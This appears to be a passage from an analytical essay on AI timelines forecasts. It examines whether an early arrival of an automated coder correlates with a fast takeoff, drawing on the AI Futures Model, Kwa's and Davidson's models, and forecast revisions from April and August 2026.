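Although Kwa didn't design his model to forecast takeoff, it can be used to estimate the time from partial to nearly full automation, a measure like Davidson's. The share of tasks automated follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute. A rough calculation can assume that AI can do 25% of tasks now and that effective compute keeps growing at Kwa's starting rates, 5-fold a year from software and 2.6-fold from hardware.

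| Effective compute needed to go from 50% to 73% automation | Years until 50% automation | Years from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times as much | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| 67 times as much | 1.8 | 7.5 |

Both columns rise by the same proportion because the same input stretches the whole curve. Early arrival at 50% automation therefore goes with a faster rise to 99%, even without research taste or an imposed correlation. The share that AI can do today affects when automation reaches 50% but not how long it then takes to reach 99%, so uncertainty about it weakens the correlation.

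The AI Futures Model starts measuring takeoff only after coding is fully automated, when speed depends mostly on research taste and experiments. Measuring from 50% automation of coding would probably show a stronger link between early arrival and fast takeoff in the same runs.

### April 2026: arrival moved, and takeoff barely did

Revisions to the forecasts also test the link, since they show whether and how takeoff changed when the modelers changed the arrival inputs. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* replaced an assumed horizon doubling time of 5.5 months with 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he requires for an AC from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

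Kokotajlo's median AC date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Arithmetic reproduces Kokotajlo's shift. In April, late 2029 was about 3.6 years away. Reducing the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 shortens this to about 2.6 years. Cutting the required horizon to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or about six more months, which gives mid-2028.

The medians for "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, also moved about a year and a half earlier. So the interval between the two medians stayed roughly the same. That fits the evidence that time-horizon inputs change when takeoff begins and have little effect on how long it lasts. At two months per year of delay, a shift of a year and a half would shorten takeoff by only three months, which the rounded dates would hide. (The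 interval between two medians can also differ from the median interval.)

The forecasters revised arrival much more than takeoff, which also bears on the imposed correlation. In the December simulation, runs with faster improvement in coding tended to have faster improvement in taste, so anyone who believed that correlation should have expected taste to improve faster after learning that coding was improving faster. But the April post mentions no change to Lifland's taste inputs and only "minor changes" to Kokotajlo's takeoff inputs, which made his takeoff slightly faster. The implied adjustment may have been too small to bother with, or the modelers may have treated the new doubling time partly as a correction to the measurements, since METR had just revised its task suite.

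In the comments on the forum copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), another forecaster reports views close to Lifland's, but with an earlier AC and a later TED-AI. One forecaster's medians can therefore combine earlier arrival with slower takeoff, but they don't show what the same forecaster would expect if the AC came especially early or late.

### August 2026: a slower takeoff and two new ways to date the AC

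In August the arrival dates moved slightly earlier again, while a change to the model made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Earlier versions let AI benefit from better algorithms without allowing time to train a new AI model. The AI Futures Project now simulates the leading company's training runs.

The December results suggest that early arrivals include most of the very fast takeoffs. If so, the new delay should shrink the difference in takeoff speed between early and late runs. The update has separate charts of arrival and takeoff but no new estimate of the link between them.

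Lifland changed his taste inputs in the opposite direction, towards faster takeoff, after seeing results from a forthcoming P-Zero evaluation. He raised the taste slope from 2.1 to 2.3 and the advantage of top researchers over median ones from 3.7 to 4. Kwa's summary of the equations makes m, the number of taste doublings per doubling of effective compute, proportional to the slope and to the logarithm of that advantage. Keeping β at 0.315 for everyone and starting from Lifland's December value of b, a rough calculation gives:

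| Forecaster | Taste slope | Top researcher's advantage | Estimated b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 | 1.07 |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | 0.89 |

Changing each of Lifland's inputs by less than 10% removes about two-thirds of the lengthening between doublings. With Halstead's or Kokotajlo's inputs, taste alone would make progress accelerate. Their values of β may differ from Lifland's, so the last two rows are less certain.

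The update also adds two ways to set the AC requirement. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simplified version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the AC. Uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the AC would arrive around May 2028.

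All three methods give similar AC dates, which makes the forecasters somewhat more confident about arrival. But neither today's uplift nor a company's revenue measures how fast AI's research taste will improve, so this agreement adds little to what they know about takeoff. The post doesn't explain whether the correlation with taste now applies to the uplift and revenue inputs. If it applies only to the time-horizon inputs, giving weight to the new methods would weaken the link between early arrival and fast takeoff.

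### Keeping the pairs together while adjusting them

Halstead's adjustments preserve more of the joint distribution than Lifland's separate adjustments in December. The model gave a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident, so he lowered the chances to 60% and 80% by giving early runs less weight and late runs more. Each run kept its own takeoff duration, so any link between arrival and takeoff carries over. If 50% of the runs that reached an AC before 2030 and 30% of the later runs had fast takeoffs, the new weights would lower the overall share of fast takeoffs from 44% to 42%.

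He also adjusted the takeoff durations, which probably weakens the link. To allow for the automation of chip design and production, which the model omits, he gave each run a maximum takeoff length, drawn with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. On average, this shortens a 12-year takeoff to about 7.3 years, but a 3-year takeoff only to 2.75. He also set a minimum of six months, with 25% probability, to allow for unforeseen bottlenecks. Both changes bring fast and slow takeoffs closer together. Modeling hardware automation properly would have a similar effect if late runs have more of the slow takeoffs.

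### Kokotajlo's doubt: late arrival with more compute

Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, is unsure about the link between early arrival and fast takeoff. He writes in the AI Futures Project's December post: "I'm not sure that's correct and want to think about it more." He partly expects a late takeoff to be extremely fast, because companies would have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then, and the first methods to reach the relevant milestones would use it inefficiently. AI researchers could then quickly improve those methods and run the improved versions on all that compute.

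The claim about accumulated compute is right about the stock of compute. In Kwa's projection for METR, which approximates the AI Futures Model's projection after 2030, compute doubles in 2030 and its growth then slows gradually. By 2040, compute is about 550 times its 2030 level and growing 1.7-fold a year.

But a larger stock of chips doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, because researchers will already have used the chips to find the easier ideas. In the AI Futures Model, 550 times as much experiment compute raises throughput at most about 60-fold, if coding labour keeps pace. With β at 0.315, that gain just offsets the greater difficulty of finding ideas if software efficiency grows about 3.7-fold a year between 2030 and 2040. If it grows faster, for example at Kwa's starting rate of 5-fold a year, progress is slower in 2040 than in 2030.

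Coding labour may not keep pace with the supply of chips, which supports Kokotajlo's argument. Kwa assumes that the human workforce grows by only 10% a year after 2029. If there are more chips than people can use well, fully automating coding removes a serious labour shortage and research speeds up sharply. In Kwa's simulations, each human or AI coder has much less compute than today if 99% automation arrives around 2030, but about as much as today if it arrives around 2035. Experiments should therefore be less of a bottleneck in the later runs.

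The AI Futures Model includes both the accumulated compute and its slowing growth. In the modeler's tests, a later AC still led to a slightly longer takeoff, because slower compute growth lengthened takeoff more than the larger stock of compute shortened it. However, the tests covered only a few sets of inputs, and all of them delayed the AC by changing the time-horizon inputs.

Davidson's work supports both sides. Early arrival leaves more room to raise the share of chips used in the largest training run, so a bigger chip stock in 2040 need not include a bigger unused reserve. But his automation milestones in the Open Philanthropy summary also require enough chips to run the AI, which developers may lack if the training requirement is very low. This shortage under early arrival is the counterpart to Kokotajlo's argument that late arrival comes with plenty of compute.

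The claim about inefficient methods depends more on why the AC is late. If the AC always needs the same effective compute, and a run that reaches it in 2040 has 550 times the chips of a run that reaches it in 2030, then the 2040 run's software must be 550 times less efficient. Better algorithms should then be easy to find, and at β = 0.315 each unit of research effort would improve software about 7 times as fast. With the 60-fold gain in throughput as well, software would improve more than 400 times as fast as in the 2030 run.

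However, if research were that productive, the software wouldn't still be so inefficient in 2040, so something must have held it back. If the reason is that research is harder in that run than the modelers expect, it stays hard after the AC arrives, and takeoff may be slow. Takeoff is fast only if the obstacle disappears by the time the AC arrives.

A missing idea would be such an obstacle. Kokotajlo considers two candidates especially plausible, current AI's inability to keep learning after training and its need for far more data than people. If solving one of these problems took until 2040, chips would accumulate in the meantime, and the first method that worked would probably be crude and easy to improve. The AI Futures Model doesn't include missing ideas, because its software efficiency rises smoothly with research effort. Its positive correlation therefore describes futures in which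 the AC is late because progress is gradual, and provides little evidence about futures in which the AC is late because one breakthrough is missing.

Regulation could have a similar effect. If governments restricted AI research for several years while companies kept building data centres, the AC would arrive late even though the research had become no harder, and takeoff could be fast once the restrictions ended. Since August the project's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude this case.
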